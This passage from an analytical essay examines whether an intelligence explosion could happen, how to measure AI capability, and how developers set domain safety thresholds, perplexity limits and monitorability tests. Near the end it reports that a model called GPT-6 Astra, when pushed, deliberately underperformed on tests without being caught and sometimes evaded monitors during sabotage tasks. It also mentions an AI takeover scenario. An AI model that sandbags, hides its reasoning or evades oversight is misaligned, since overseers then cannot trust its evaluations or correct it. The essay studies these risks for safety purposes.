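If the first system has δ times as much G as we do, the *n*th can have at least δⁿ times as much. A hundredfold increase takes log 100 / log δ generations, which is 49 if each system has 10 per cent more G than its creator and 7 if each has twice as much. So G explodes, and H with it, unless something prevents the systems from using their abilities.

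This answers Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection, because one capacity grows rather than intelligence overall. But it requires a scale that does more than rank systems by that capacity, since we can say that one system has twice as much G as another only if G has a true zero and meaningful ratios. Lewis's doubts about units apply to programming ability as well as to intelligence.

Kelly imagines the intelligence explosion as the appearance of many new kinds of mind, more like the burst of new animals in the Cambrian period than a nuclear blast. The two kinds of explosion could happen together. Kelly's own list of possible minds includes one that can create a greater mind, which can create a yet greater one, and so on. Chalmers's argument requires only one family of systems like that, however many other kinds of mind there are.

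### Whether AI research skill could be the capacity that grows

AI research is a more direct candidate for G than programming, because AI researchers' job is to build better AI systems. But the research involves several skills, such as choosing questions, writing code, designing experiments and interpreting results. One system might be better at writing code and another at choosing questions, so ranking systems by research skill raises the same problem as ranking them by intelligence.

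Evaluators could get a single number by fixing a target and conditions. For example, they could give each system the same computers for a year and count how many times it halves the computation needed to train a model to a certain standard. A system that reduced the computation to a quarter would score two, and one that made no progress would score zero. This measure has a true zero and meaningful ratios, at least for savings in computation, and evaluators can use it without deciding what intelligence is.

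It is less clear that research skill amplifies itself in the way Chalmers's argument requires. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argues that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on implausible assumptions about growth. Kelly gives one reason for doubt when he criticizes "thinkism", his term for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider, and inventing new kinds of mind also takes experiments, data, and trial and error.

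Suppose human AI researchers spend 40 per cent of a project thinking and programming and 60 per cent waiting for experiments to finish. A system that thought and programmed ten times as fast would still need 64 per cent of the original time, so research would be only about 1.6 times as fast. A better researcher might need fewer experiments and so spend less time waiting, but the example shows how a large gain in one ability can produce a much smaller gain in progress.

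Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. He replies that small differences in ability can lead to large differences in what people design. He compares Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. The comparison gives some support to his claim, but it doesn't show that the resulting machine would have as large a lead when it designed the next one.

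An essay published on 22 November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, provides some recent evidence. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), he attributes OpenAI's faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation. He thinks AI may help find improvements to pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, as early as 2027. So AI seems to be speeding up AI research somewhat, but by much less than the proportionate increases that Chalmers's argument needs.

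Research skill (G) would also have to bring other abilities (H) with it. Chalmers calls this a substantive open question, but he notes that even if G didn't correlate with H itself, it could correlate with the ability to create systems that have H. This makes the requirement easier to meet. If each ability takes its own work to improve, as in Epoch's "contingent" world, a system that excelled at AI research might know no chemistry but still be able to build one that did. It would need the right data, though, and some data come only from slow experiments or dealing with people.

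### Safety thresholds for separate domains

Chalmers thinks that if anything prevents an intelligence explosion, it will most likely be a lack of motivation, because people or machines may choose not to build more capable successors. Anyone making that choice needs to know when a system is becoming too capable. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. Setting such a limit requires a measure of how far AI is ahead of people, and dominance can establish only that it is ahead.

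Developers already make safety decisions without measuring such a distance, by setting thresholds for separate domains. OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities, its Preparedness Framework, include a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI explained in August 2026 that a model can reach it in either of two ways:

- by finding unknown security flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and developing working ways to exploit them, without human intervention
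- by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower "High" level. In August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level. After further tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold.

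The threshold specifies targets and some of the conditions, such as having no person guide each step. OpenAI has to decide how many systems count as "many" and which count as well protected. But it doesn't have to compare Astra with people, because Astra would need the same safeguards whether it was slightly better or slightly worse than the best human hackers.

Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, one of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2. CB-1 concerns significant help for people with basic technical training in making known kinds of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns help with new kinds of weapon that could do much more damage than past catastrophes. Both thresholds concern what people could do with the model's help, so the performance belongs to the person and the tool together, as with Notto and his notebook.

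Separate thresholds also make weights unnecessary. Suppose a model scores 95 for cyberattacks and 20 for each of two other dangerous abilities. Its average is 45, so a rule based on the average might require no safeguards. A cybersecurity threshold would require them no matter how badly the model did at everything else. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes such safeguards for Astra, including stricter isolation during development and monitoring of everything the model does inside the company.

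Claims about danger don't require a machine that is smarter than us at everything. Yudkowsky and Soares's book describes an AI takeover that begins with systems only slightly smarter than people, and they think a machine could probably cause human extinction without being fully superintelligent.

### Abilities that nobody listed

Thresholds for separate domains work only for abilities that somebody thought to list. They can also miss dangerous combinations. A model might fall just short of the thresholds for cyberattacks and for deceiving people but be very dangerous because it could do both fairly well.

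Tests can also fail to detect an ability on the list. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that developers monitor for signs of bad behaviour. When pushed to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and sometimes escaped detection during sabotage tasks. OpenAI saw this mostly when it had instructed Astra to evade them, and in other tests Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. Still, if a model can hide an ability, a low score is weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

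A single index could help because it might rise before anyone knows which new abilities will come with it. OpenAI proposes using perplexity, which it calls "our closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and lower is better. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on a fixed sample of its internal code. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37 per cent, and GPT-4 about 40 per cent.

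Pachocki expects that new abilities may appear when the figure reaches 0.68 to 0.70, where the probability would be about 50 per cent, but he says he doesn't know what they would be. Nobody can write a domain threshold for an unknown ability, but developers could agree to stop at a certain perplexity until they had better safeguards. Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to pass a common limit on capability until they can monitor their models' behaviour better, though he doesn't propose 0.68 to 0.70 as that limit.

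However, perplexity is itself a score on one task, predicting a particular set of text. Exame points out that laboratories use different data, so their figures aren't directly comparable, and that later training can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured in the first stage. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore have very different abilities. Perplexity also doesn't show how much smarter a model is than people, because guessing the next token in OpenAI's code is a poor test of a person's intelligence.

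An index based on many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, depends less on one text, but a specialised model could score low on it and still be dangerous in its own field. Any index gives more warning the more closely it correlates with abilities nobody has tested. Developers could check this correlation by looking back at abilities they discovered late, such as Astra's skill at evading monitors. The index would be a useful warning if models from different companies gained such an ability at about the same index level. If those levels varied widely, a common limit would stop some models too early and others too late.

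There is good reason to use an index to decide when to stop and test a model, and separate tests to decide which safeguards it needs, because a false alarm from an index delays a harmless model, while a gap in a list of tests can let a dangerous one through. OpenAI similarly proposes using perplexity to help define the thresholds, but basing permission to pass the first one mainly on monitorability, meaning how well people can detect what a model is doing. Monitorability compares a model with its human overseers on a single target. Altman worries that AI systems "vastly beyond our understanding" may also be beyond our control, and developers can test whether overseers still catch a model's sabotage without measuring how much smarter it is than they are.
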